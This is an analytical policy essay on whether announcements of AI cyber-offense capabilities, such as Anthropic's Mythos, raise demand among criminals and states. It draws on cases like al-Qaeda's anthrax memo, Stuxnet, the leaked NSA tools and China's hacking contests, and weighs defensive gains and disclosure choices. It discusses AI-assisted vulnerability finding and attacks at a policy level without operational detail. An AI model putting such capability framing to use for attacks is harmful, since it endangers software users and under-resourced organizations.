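Many of the organizations that report AI-assisted attacks sell protection against them. Google's announcement of autonomous attacks also promotes its AI Threat Defense product, and McCarthy and Ramati point readers to Wiz's detection features. In *ARTEX and AI Attack Tools* (2026), Lake argues that good threat intelligence must start with first-hand scanning data, which her employer, Censys, sells. Her argument may still be right, since companies that repeat each other's lists can repeat each other's mistakes.

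These incentives have the clearest effect when a company publishes impressions rather than incidents. Darktrace's *State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) reports that 87% of the security professionals surveyed were seeing more AI-driven threats. Staff who have read many reports about AI attacks may be quicker to attribute a suspicious email to AI. The survey would then partly measure how publicity affects defenders, even if attackers had changed nothing.

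Several reports can also rest on the same evidence. Wiz calls Google Threat Intelligence Group its "internal partners" and contributed to the group's coverage, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Cisco Talos combines its own observations with published reports. Counting every article about an ARTEX attack as a new case would count some attacks several times.

Companies often have good reasons to withhold the underlying data. Victims may want to remain anonymous, and a full description could help the attackers or their imitators. But without the data, other researchers can't check whether the company mistook a fast script for an AI agent or changed its methods between reports. A company could let an outside team examine a random sample of cases in confidence and publish how often the team agreed. It could also publish how many accounts or intrusions it examined, so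 that readers could tell whether attackers were using AI more or the company was searching more.

AI use that leaves no trace biases the record in the other direction. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private computers has no account for an AI company to ban. If the model only translates stolen documents or helps plan an attack, the victim's systems may contain no sign of it. Investigators are therefore likely to know most about careless attackers, including operators who left their ARTEX consoles open to the internet.

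Current frameworks are fairly easy to detect because they are so noisy, but the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier. *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites Amazon executives as saying that attackers can already blend in even when their tools leave recognizable traces. If attackers learn to hide these traces or move to private models, recorded AI-assisted attacks could fall while the real number rises. The commercial bias and the missing traces distort the count in opposite directions, but nobody knows the size of either, so we can't assume they cancel out.

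## Whether publicity draws in states and armed groups

Publicity could affect states less than criminals, because states may already know about a new attack method from spies, their own research or the tools rivals use against them. It could also affect states more, because a rival's public success gives them a reason to catch up that most criminals don't have.

Craig (2020), in *Capabilities and conflict in the cyber domain*, examined which countries acquired military hacking units, national cyber strategies and similar capabilities between 2000 and 2017. Technical skill in the population made this possible, and external threats and rivalries provided the motive. Publicity can make a rival look more threatening, but it doesn't give a country more programmers. Calderaro and Craig (2020), in *Transnational Governance of Cybersecurity*, found that scientific and technical knowledge was the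 most robust explanation for how much cyber capacity a country has, which contradicted explanations based on security threats. The two works measure somewhat different things, but both suggest that wanting a capability isn't enough without the technical skill to develop it.

American University (2026) summarizes a study by William Akoto in which a small group of highly capable states conducted most of the sustained hacking campaigns and rarely scaled them back. If he is right, one announcement about AI offensive capabilities is unlikely to turn a weak state into a persistent attacker. It could still change what the capable states spend money on.

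### Al-Qaeda and the warnings about biological weapons

On April 15, 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later al-Qaeda's leader, wrote a memo to its military chief about a book he was reading on biological and chemical weapons. He said the group had noticed these weapons only after "the enemy drew our attention to them" with frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. The two men started a weapons programme the next month. People cite the memo as an example of an attention hazard. It came from one of two computers that the journalist Alan Cullison bought in Kabul, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* reproduces parts of it.

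This is unusually good evidence, because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies credit. It is less clear which warnings he meant. He may have meant a television appearance in November 1997, when US defense secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Former CIA director George Tenet instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. That attack was also publicized, but through news reports of a real attack rather than an official's warning about a possible one.

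Al-Qaeda already wanted weapons of mass destruction. It had a committee for them in the early 1990s, and Harmouch (2026) attributes its work on them to a longstanding ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript by a purported member of the group's leadership council. The manuscript suggests that members hoped to deter the United States and raise the group's stature, and that they looked for nuclear weapons first. The warnings seem to have directed an existing search toward a particular weapon, which is what Bostrom means by an attention hazard.

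The programme achieved little, and al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack. It had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and its first scientist, a Pakistani microbiologist, failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon the laboratory in Kandahar after the US-led invasion in October 2001. However, a US commission later concluded that the programme was further along than intelligence agencies had first thought, and Deccan Herald cites an account that al-Qaeda did acquire deadly strains.

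Al-Zawahiri had picked out the badly misleading claim that such weapons were easy to make. Even Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, managed only to spray a harmless vaccine strain over Tokyo in 1993. An exaggerated warning can therefore create demand that doesn't produce a working weapon, although a richer or more patient group might have kept trying.

### Iran after Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it destroyed more than 1,000 centrifuges. Iran began carrying out many more cyberattacks after Stuxnet was discovered in 2010. The publicity may have contributed to this, but Iran was also the victim and may have been responding to the attack itself.

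Iran's hacking began before Stuxnet became public. Anderson and Sadjadpour (2018), in *Iran's Cyber Threat*, find little evidence of state-aligned activity before 2007, but describe how pro-government hackers spied on the opposition and disrupted its websites during the protests after the disputed election of June 2009. Freilich (2024), in *The Iranian Cyber Threat*, traces Iran's interest in cyber operations to both the protests and Stuxnet. INSS (2024), the Israeli institute that published Freilich's study, describes Stuxnet as a national shock that led Iran to accelerate a programme still at an early stage.

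Iran also learned from the attacks themselves. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) describes a leaked April 2013 document from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A destructive attack hit Iran's oil industry in April 2012, and in August Iran destroyed data on tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The NSA said this showed "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". Intercepted communications indicated that Iran's attacks on US banks, which also began that August, were retaliation for Western action against its nuclear sector.

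Some of this learning required no publicity. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) reports that the same document describes how the United States and Britain tried to limit the damage after Iran found their hacking tools. However, Iran copied the tactic of destroying data rather than the engineering behind Stuxnet, which Anderson and Sadjadpour considered far beyond its hackers' abilities.

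Publicity may have mattered more by providing a justification for attacks. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered the attacks on Natanz. Obama had worried that any American acknowledgment would help others justify their own attacks. When the US later accused Iranians of attacking its banks, an Iranian deputy foreign minister replied that a government that had attacked Iran's nuclear sites was in no position to accuse anyone.

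Comparing Iran with similar countries would help separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being attacked. Governments everywhere could read about Stuxnet, but only Iran lost centrifuges. If countries with similar resources and rivalries also sped up their cyber programmes after 2010, publicity would be a plausible reason, but if only Iran did, the attack itself would be the better explanation. Craig's data cover the right years for this comparison.

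### The leaked NSA tools

Starting in the summer of 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA hacking tools, and many attackers rushed to use them, as HSToday recounts. One tool, a Windows exploit called EternalBlue, helped the WannaCry ransomware spread around the world in May 2017, an attack the US government later blamed on North Korea. The NotPetya worm used the same exploit and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage. Just Security's *The Latest GRU Indictment* describes the US charges against Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya.

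Both attacks happened mainly because the attackers obtained a working exploit, which headlines about the leak alone would not have given them. NotPetya came after WannaCry, so the Russian officers behind it had also seen a public demonstration of what EternalBlue could do. They had the code regardless of WannaCry, so the timing can't show whether its fame influenced them.

Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019) reports that a Chinese group known as Buckeye was using a version of DoublePulsar, another of the NSA tools, in March 2016, well before the Shadow Brokers released it. Symantec's *Buckeye* leaves open how the group obtained it. CERT-EU's *Gothic Panda possibly used DoublePulsar a year before the Shadow Brokers leak* (2019) reaches the same conclusion, but it relies on Symantec's research, so it isn't independent confirmation. Lechtik and Grossman's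 *UPSynergy* (2019) adds that the group had built its own capabilities and equipped its attack tool with a Windows zero-day. A study that attributed every use of the NSA tools to the leak would be wrong about Buckeye's early attacks.

### A public hacking contest and its Chinese successors

The closest precedent for an AI demonstration is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems, working without human help, found flaws in software, patched them in their own copies and exploited them in their opponents' copies. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against 14 human teams and finished last, though it led some of them for a while.

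*Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) traces China's response to the contest, which Chinese policymakers had followed since 2014. Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a government think tank, called Mayhem's performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", after the program that had beaten a world champion at the board game Go. In a 2017 article on what China should learn from US automated hacking, he urged the country to speed up work on similar systems for both attack and defence.

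Later that year China held its first Robot Hacking Games in Wuhan, with the Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, among the supervisors. The organizers tried to recreate DARPA's contest, and the teams decorated their server racks the same way. A military university won. DARPA never repeated its contest, but China had held at least seven such competitions by 2021, some under military supervision.

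Publicity was one of several influences. President Xi Jinping had called for China to become a "cyber powerhouse" in 2014, before the contest, and Cary also names AlphaGo and WannaCry, which had infected computers in China, as events that shaped Xu's thinking. Some of the technology was also available, since one Chinese team reportedly just copied code that a participant in the US contest had published. China would probably have worked on automated hacking anyway, so the contest may mainly have made it start earlier and provided a format.

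The path from these competitions to attacks is also unclear. Chinese authorities have used techniques from other hacking contests for surveillance in Xinjiang, and Cary expects them to use these competitions the same way. But when he wrote, nobody had publicly assembled a complete system that could find, exploit and patch flaws. The systems didn't use machine learning, so the case shows how a state reacts to an impressive demonstration but not how quickly it could reproduce a modern AI model.

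The four historical cases differ in how well they support the claim that publicity raises demand.

| Case | Main driver | Evidence that publicity raised demand |
|---|---|---|
| Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme | Existing ambition, which public warnings redirected | Strong for interest and a small programme; no attack followed |
| Iran after Stuxnet | Being attacked, on top of unrest at home | Weak |
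| WannaCry and NotPetya | Obtaining a tool | Weak, because news and code arrived together |
| China's Robot Hacking Games | A rival's demonstration, combined with existing national goals | Fairly strong for research; unclear for attacks |

### China's response to Mythos

In June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 presented an AI system for finding software flaws. Its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called it the "Chinese Mythos", according to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*. He claimed it had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3%. He estimated that Chinese models were 20% to 30% behind the best American ones, but said China could not wait for them to catch up, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*.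 Zhou also called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and argued that China needed a team of specialized AI agents instead of a direct copy, according to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026).

360's project is older than the comparison with Mythos. On April 24, only 17 days after Anthropic's announcement, Insurance Journal (2026) reported that 360 had been saying for months that its AI agent had found close to 1,000 unknown flaws. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that these included flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. 360's interest in automated flaw-finding dates back to at least 2021, when a report by Cary quoted its chief executive as calling the technology an "Assassin's Mace" for China, a term for a weapon that gives the weaker side an advantage over a stronger enemy.

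The number of flaws 360 claimed more than tripled between April and June. The company may have invested more because of Mythos, but it may also have used better models or counted more loosely. Like the sellers who borrowed WormGPT's name, it had a commercial reason to mention a famous rival. It also has close ties to the Chinese state, including responsibility for a centre that brings together military and civilian cybersecurity work. Its statements are therefore relevant to state demand, but they aren't evidence of a government decision.

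Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, responded more directly. In September he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, so he was reacting to their reported capabilities. This is strong evidence that the publicity reached the top of a foreign intelligence service.

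Chen's article is weak evidence that publicity made the service want more offensive tools. Chen wrote about threats to China and didn't discuss the service's own hacking. Unlike al-Zawahiri, he was also writing for publication, and he used the article to criticize US export controls and closed AI models. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) describes private fear of a model that China could not access, in the weeks before a meeting between Xi and President Trump. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) goes further, claiming that Chinese security companies and state universities were radically reshaping both their defensive and offensive capabilities. That article is unsigned, and showing a change in offensive work would require better evidence.

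States were using AI in attacks before the Mythos announcement in April 2026, as in the Russian malware and the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025. Martin also mentions leaked documents about a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. The platform may also have been used to train AI. The announcement can't have created this demand, though it may have increased it.

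China's reaction is a poor guide to what less capable states will do. In a 2018 report, Anderson and Sadjadpour found that Iranian hackers worked in teams of no more than ten, often with simple methods, and sometimes used pirated copies of professional penetration-testing tools. Iran may have changed since then, but a state that works this way can't build its own Mythos, however much it hears about the model. It would probably respond more to a free framework such as ARTEX, as criminals did.

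Procurement records could provide better evidence than speeches. A military tender for automated exploit writing that mentioned Mythos would link publicity to spending. Researchers could also compare how budgets for such tools and for other military software changed after April 2026. They would have to exclude projects that officials had approved earlier, because a tender issued in May could reflect a decision from the previous year.

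### The Five Eyes warning

Public warnings can also lead states to spend more on defence or to negotiate. On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They asked business leaders to patch faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, replace unsupported software and prepare for breaches (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026).

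The statement gave foreign governments little they could use. It names no AI model and describes no method of attack. It came 11 weeks after the Mythos announcement, so any intelligence service that was paying attention already knew about the capability. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* connected the warning to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Daybreak. In *AI models capable of devastating attacks on governments and business months away*, Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre pointed out that China or other states might be developing equally advanced models.

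The Five Eyes warning could have had more influence on small groups that knew less. It describes AI as lowering barriers for malicious actors, and al-Zawahiri had noticed a similar message about biological weapons. Unlike the claim about biological weapons, the claim about AI is easy for criminals to test on a model they already have. There is no direct evidence that the warning led any state or armed group to seek AI tools, so it is weak evidence of an advertising effect.

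The warning's defensive effect is also uncertain. Martin wrote in mid-September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since the warning, but that attacks had not risen in proportion. Organizations may have patched faster because of the warning, or attackers may not have caught up yet. Britain's cyber agency later said that AI-assisted attacks began rising in September, which fits the second explanation better, although attacks might have risen even more without the warning.

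A public demonstration might also deter a rival by showing that it would lose an exchange of attacks. Both Zhou's comparison with nuclear weapons and al-Qaeda's early interest in them reflect this hope. Craig found the opposite pattern in cyberspace, where states with greater capabilities were more often involved in attacks between rivals. This correlation doesn't prove that capabilities cause attacks, because states that expect a conflict are also likely to prepare for one. Diplomacy seems to have worked better in Iran's case. The cycle of disruptive attacks between Iran and the United States subsided after the 2015 nuclear deal, although Iranian hackers presumably knew as much as before.

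## What publicity gives defenders and how announcements can be framed

Even if the Five Eyes warning made some criminals more interested in AI, it could still have reduced the number of successful attacks. Publicity is harmful on balance only if the attacks it encourages do more damage than it prevents. It can prevent attacks by persuading organizations to patch earlier, managers to spend more on security and governments to tighten their rules.

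### How much defence would offset the extra demand

Suppose attackers make N attempts a month and a share s of them succeed. Publicity raises the number of attempts by a fraction a. It also prompts defenders to act, which lowers the success rate by a fraction b. The number of successful attacks becomes

N × (1 + a) × s × (1 − b)

This is lower than the original N × s if b is greater than a/(1 + a). If publicity raises attempts by 25%, successful attacks fall only if defenders cut the success rate by more than 20%. If attempts double, the cut has to be more than half. Both a and b include only changes caused by the publicity, so a bank that was going to patch faster anyway adds nothing to b.

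Even if publicity lowers the total number of successful attacks, it can leave some organizations worse off. In a hypothetical example, 60 of every 100 successful attacks hit organizations that have the resources to respond to the news, and 40 hit organizations that don't. After the news, attempts against both groups rise by 25%, and the first group cuts the success rate of attacks against it by 40%. Successful attacks fall from 60 to 45 in the first group and rise from 40 to 50 in the second, so the total falls from 100 to 95.

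The result also depends on the length of the period considered. Criminals can react to news within hours, while many patches take months to install, so publicity could raise attacks at first and lower them later. A full comparison would also account for the damage each attack does and the cost of the extra defence. Nobody has measured a or b for an AI announcement.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

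*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists conditions that determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news, and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile. Announcing a withheld model can evidently lead others to reproduce it, although these students did not intend to cause harm.

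A publication helps attackers more if they can use the knowledge and would not have obtained it otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that it most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem, how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how easily it can spread.

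Software flaws meet most of these conditions, which is why disclosing them often improves security. The middle column of the table below follows Shevlane and Dafoe, and the right column applies their questions to announcements like the one about Mythos.

| Question | A single software flaw | An AI cyber demonstration without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers learn it anyway? | Often, because flaws are easier to find than scientific discoveries | Often, if they test public models themselves |
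| Can they use what they read? | Yes, if it includes enough detail | Only with a comparable model and the skill to direct it |
| Does a good fix exist? | Yes, a patch removes the flaw | For each flaw, but not for the model's ability to find others |
| Does the fix spread easily? | Often, through automatic updates | Less easily when thousands of fixes are due at once |

Such a demonstration probably has the most influence on people who can build an automated search around a public model but hadn't thought it worth the effort. Many forum novices couldn't act on it, since they couldn't get useful results from AI tools. A well-funded intelligence service may learn little from it because it runs its own tests. As public models become easier to direct, more novices will be able to act on such demonstrations.

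Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively argue that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. For example, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. This reason applies to AI-written phishing but applies less to attacks on software. However, some software is also hard to fix, such as software on old devices that no longer receive updates. Shevlane and Dafoe describe the same problem with master-key locks. A researcher published a weakness in them in 2003, when the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

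Publishers often argue that somebody else will soon announce the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask which decision they would want the whole field to make, because otherwise every publisher can use the others as an excuse. That is reasonable advice for setting policy, but anyone estimating the effect of one announcement still has to consider what others would have announced without it. OpenAI was finishing a model similar to Mythos in April 2026, so if Anthropic had said nothing, the news might have been delayed only briefly.

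### Firefox and other gains from access

The best-documented defensive gains from Mythos came from using the model. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains how the team used AI to find and fix bugs in Firefox. The engineers built software that directs an AI model to one file at a time, asks it to find a bug there and requires a test case that triggers the bug. Plausible but false reports had made earlier experiments impractical, and the test cases let the engineers discard them. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

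Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. About a third of those 111 came from Mythos and another third, roughly 37, came from other AI models. Those 37 alone exceed the total for a typical month of 2025. Anthropic emphasizes that Mythos found over ten times as many Firefox bugs as Claude Opus 4.6 had, but Mozilla had greatly improved its search software in the meantime, so the model accounts for only part of the increase.

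The 271 fixes can't be counted as 271 prevented attacks, because an attacker usually has to combine several serious bugs to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't test whether each bug is exploitable in practice. Mozilla still argues that defenders can now win decisively, because software has a finite number of defects and attackers who spend months looking for one lose their advantage when defects become easy to find. The argument is strongest for a product like Firefox, which has a large security team and automatic updates.

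Mozilla had been working with Anthropic since February, before the public announcement. It could have fixed the same bugs if Anthropic had provided the same access without telling anyone else, so the fixes are a benefit of the model rather than of the publicity.

Access also brought large costs. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the bank added 1,000 outside contractors to a staff of 3,000 to deal with flaws found by Mythos and other models. The bank's chief executive said it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in a quarter, but that figure also includes work on money-laundering controls.

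Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fewer resources. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count that, as of May 22, it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of patches for 97 of the flaws, or 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The company points out that most projects were still well within the usual 90-day period and that some fix flaws without saying so.

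The backlog remained months later. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September and found 202 fixed flaws. That is 0.8% of the 26,153 the company said its models had found, but maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has reported to them. Of the roughly 2,300 flaws the ledger lists as reported or fixed, about 9% were fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, which would raise that share to 18%. At either rate, the claim that patches spread easily doesn't hold for much of this software.

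### What organizations without access did

Organizations that heard about Mythos but couldn't use it, such as eurozone banks, provide better evidence of what publicity does for defenders. In May 2026 Frank Elderson, a senior supervisor at the European Central Bank (ECB), told these banks that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026). Large US banks with early access were meanwhile rushing to fix weaknesses the model had flagged.

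The ECB followed up with a letter dated July 7, Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), demanding that bank chief executives submit plans by the end of October for faster patching, better monitoring and tighter checks on suppliers. It also postponed an annual questionnaire by five months so that banks could concentrate on this work. The letter went to 110 banks, according to Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026). Eurozone banks still had no access to the restricted models at that point, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

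This is fairly good evidence that news of a capability can lead to defensive work even without access to it. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a single announcement, because Buch's letter doesn't mention Mythos and describes a long-term shift beyond any single tool. The News International's *Canadian regulator warns banks of cyber threats, citing Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that Canada's banking regulator did cite Mythos when it warned the country's largest banks in July.

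On June 10, CISA (2026), the US federal cybersecurity agency, issued new patching rules for government agencies, explaining that AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies now have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws but can postpone less important ones, according to Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026). WaterISAC's *CISA Updates Vulnerability Prioritization Amid Accelerating Threat Landscape (BOD 26-04)*, a notice for water utilities, connects the directive with the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those models came out only one day earlier, so their release can't have prompted it. The April announcement might have prompted it, but CISA was also merging and updating two older directives.

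FIS, which supplies software to banks, is more than doubling its investment in cybersecurity and has moved to monthly patches (Wong, 2026, *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws*). The flaws that Mythos exposed may have influenced these decisions more than the news about the model did. Anthropic says its project spurred many other organizations to scan their own code with public models, but doesn't say how many.

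Plans and budgets don't stop attacks until someone acts on them. Researchers could measure the effect of publicity by comparing how quickly eurozone banks installed patches before April 7 with how quickly they did so between that date and the July letter. Comparing those banks with US banks that had the model would show the value of access, since both groups had heard the news.

### How exploit writers decide what to publish

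People who write PoCs faced these decisions long before AI companies did. In a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed 16 of them about how much detail to release, when and to whom. One participant compared a PoC to a knife, which can feed a family or kill someone, and placed the responsibility on the user. Others had become more cautious. One of them had helped write a full exploit that reached the wrong people and affected several organizations, and he distanced himself from such work afterward.

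Many participants preferred to wait before publishing. One publishes only after users have had a few months to install the patch, and another holds back fully working attacks for a year or two. A third rarely gives his real code even to software makers, because he had heard of code appearing online days after someone submitted it. Another shares his code only with his national vulnerability authority, which he trusts.

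The software maker's response often changed these plans. One participant reported a flaw to Microsoft, got no satisfactory answer and posted his code online. He said a patch arrived three days later. From accounts like this, Al Alsadi and his co-authors conclude that a maker's responsiveness influences disclosure most, and they recommend that makers acknowledge reports within 48 hours.

Pride works against these precautions. Several participants enjoyed the challenge of building a complete, automated attack, and one admitted that ego plays a role. AI companies have a similar reason to publish their most impressive result. The study relies on self-reports from a small group of volunteers, all men. It explains how publishers reason, but it doesn't test whether their precautions prevented any attacks.

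### Five choices for a publisher

An AI company can apply similar precautions to an announcement. Each could interrupt a different step between publicity and attack, but most also take something away from defenders.

| Choice | Step it could affect | Possible cost to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Tell software makers first | From an attempt to a successful attack | Users don't know they are exposed |
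| Withhold working code | From interest to a working attempt | Harder to test systems and write detection rules |
| Delay technical detail | From awareness to a first attempt | Outsiders can't check the claim |
| Report failure rates and costs | From interest to spending money | Small, since the figures also help defenders plan |
| Avoid claims of ease | From awareness to interest | They may expect too few attackers |

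The exploit studies support telling software makers first, since attacks tended to start earlier when exploit code came out before the patch. But private reporting works only if the report arrives promptly and someone acts on it. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic had yet to report them. A general capability also has no single maker to notify, so Anthropic instead gave about 50 important organizations early access.

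Withholding exploit code is the precaution with the best evidence behind it, because public exploit code is associated with much more attack activity, even if the raw ratios exaggerate the effect. But withholding it protects fewer people than it used to, because AI models can now write an exploit from a published patch within hours.

Delaying detail has a similar limit. One developer whom Al Alsadi and colleagues interviewed works out what a patch fixed by comparing the old and new versions of the program, without a description. Once the patch is out, a delay mainly slows people who have neither this skill nor a model that can do it for them. Anthropic generally waits to publish details until 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. Mozilla normally keeps bug reports private for several months, but it released a small sample early because it wanted other developers to believe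 the results and start scanning their own code. The sample could also have taught attackers what the method finds.

Nobody has tested directly whether publishing failure rates and costs discourages attackers. The idea is plausible, since forum members became more sceptical of AI tools after trying them, and the British police advertisements worked by correcting a false belief. But accurate figures can also attract people. The expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $2 and 5% succeed, a working exploit costs $40 on average, which many criminals would consider a bargain. A publisher could accurately add that accounts get closed and that safeguards hinder misuse, since Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that guardrails limit harmful use.

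The main evidence for avoiding claims that attacks are easy is al-Qaeda's memo about biological weapons, in which al-Zawahiri singled out the claim that they were simple to make. Anthropic's anecdote about engineers without security training who had a working exploit by morning also makes exploits sound easy to produce. If it is accurate, defenders need to know that less skilled people may soon attack them. Anthropic could have warned them to expect more attackers without telling the story, but fewer managers might have acted on the warning alone.

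Several AI companies could jointly test how the wording of announcements affects attacker demand. For each new finding, they could randomly choose between two accurate summaries, one of which stresses costs and failures, and have outside researchers count requests for access on criminal forums. They would need many announcements, because some findings attract more interest than others regardless of wording.

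### Alarm as marketing

Critics of alarming announcements argue that companies make them for profit. The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026) points out that awe at Anthropic's technology boosts its business and would make its shares more attractive if the company went public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* places the Mythos announcement in a tradition that goes back to OpenAI in 2019. Hughes and colleagues use the term "criti-hype" for warnings that make a technology seem more powerful. They argue that these warnings attract investors and encourage regulation that only large, established companies can afford to follow.

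The missing evidence made this criticism more persuasive. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticizes Anthropic for advertising thousands of vulnerabilities without a false-positive rate or a breakdown by severity. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and objects that the company still asks the public to trust it. Yet in April Schneier on Security had described the restricted release as much like the responsible disclosure researchers had long urged. Withholding details about vulnerabilities protects users, but it also makes exaggerated claims harder for outsiders to check.

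Later figures support part of what Anthropic said. By May, reviewers, most of them from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. According to Anthropic, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as rated. Garrity found that, among the flaws that both the model and software maintainers had rated by September, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. His employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data and has its own interest in the debate.

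A company's commercial motive affects which facts it emphasizes in a warning, even if the warning is true. Claims that a model is powerful and easy to use appeal to investors and customers, but also to criminals. Emphasizing failure rates and costs might lower attacker demand, but companies have little commercial reason to do this because those facts are less useful in a sales pitch.

Anthropic replies that silence would leave defenders unprepared. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the company predicting that such capabilities could soon reach people who aren't committed to using them safely. If so, attackers will learn what the models can do by using them, and a warning mainly gives defenders more time. This argument is strongest when a comparable model is months away and defenders can do something useful before it arrives.

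Private warnings could provide some of that time without advertising the capabilities to criminals. The ECB can write to 110 banks directly, and Anthropic's partners had the model weeks before the public heard of it. A small company with no supervisor like the ECB and no contact at an AI laboratory would have to learn from the news, and it may be the least able to respond.
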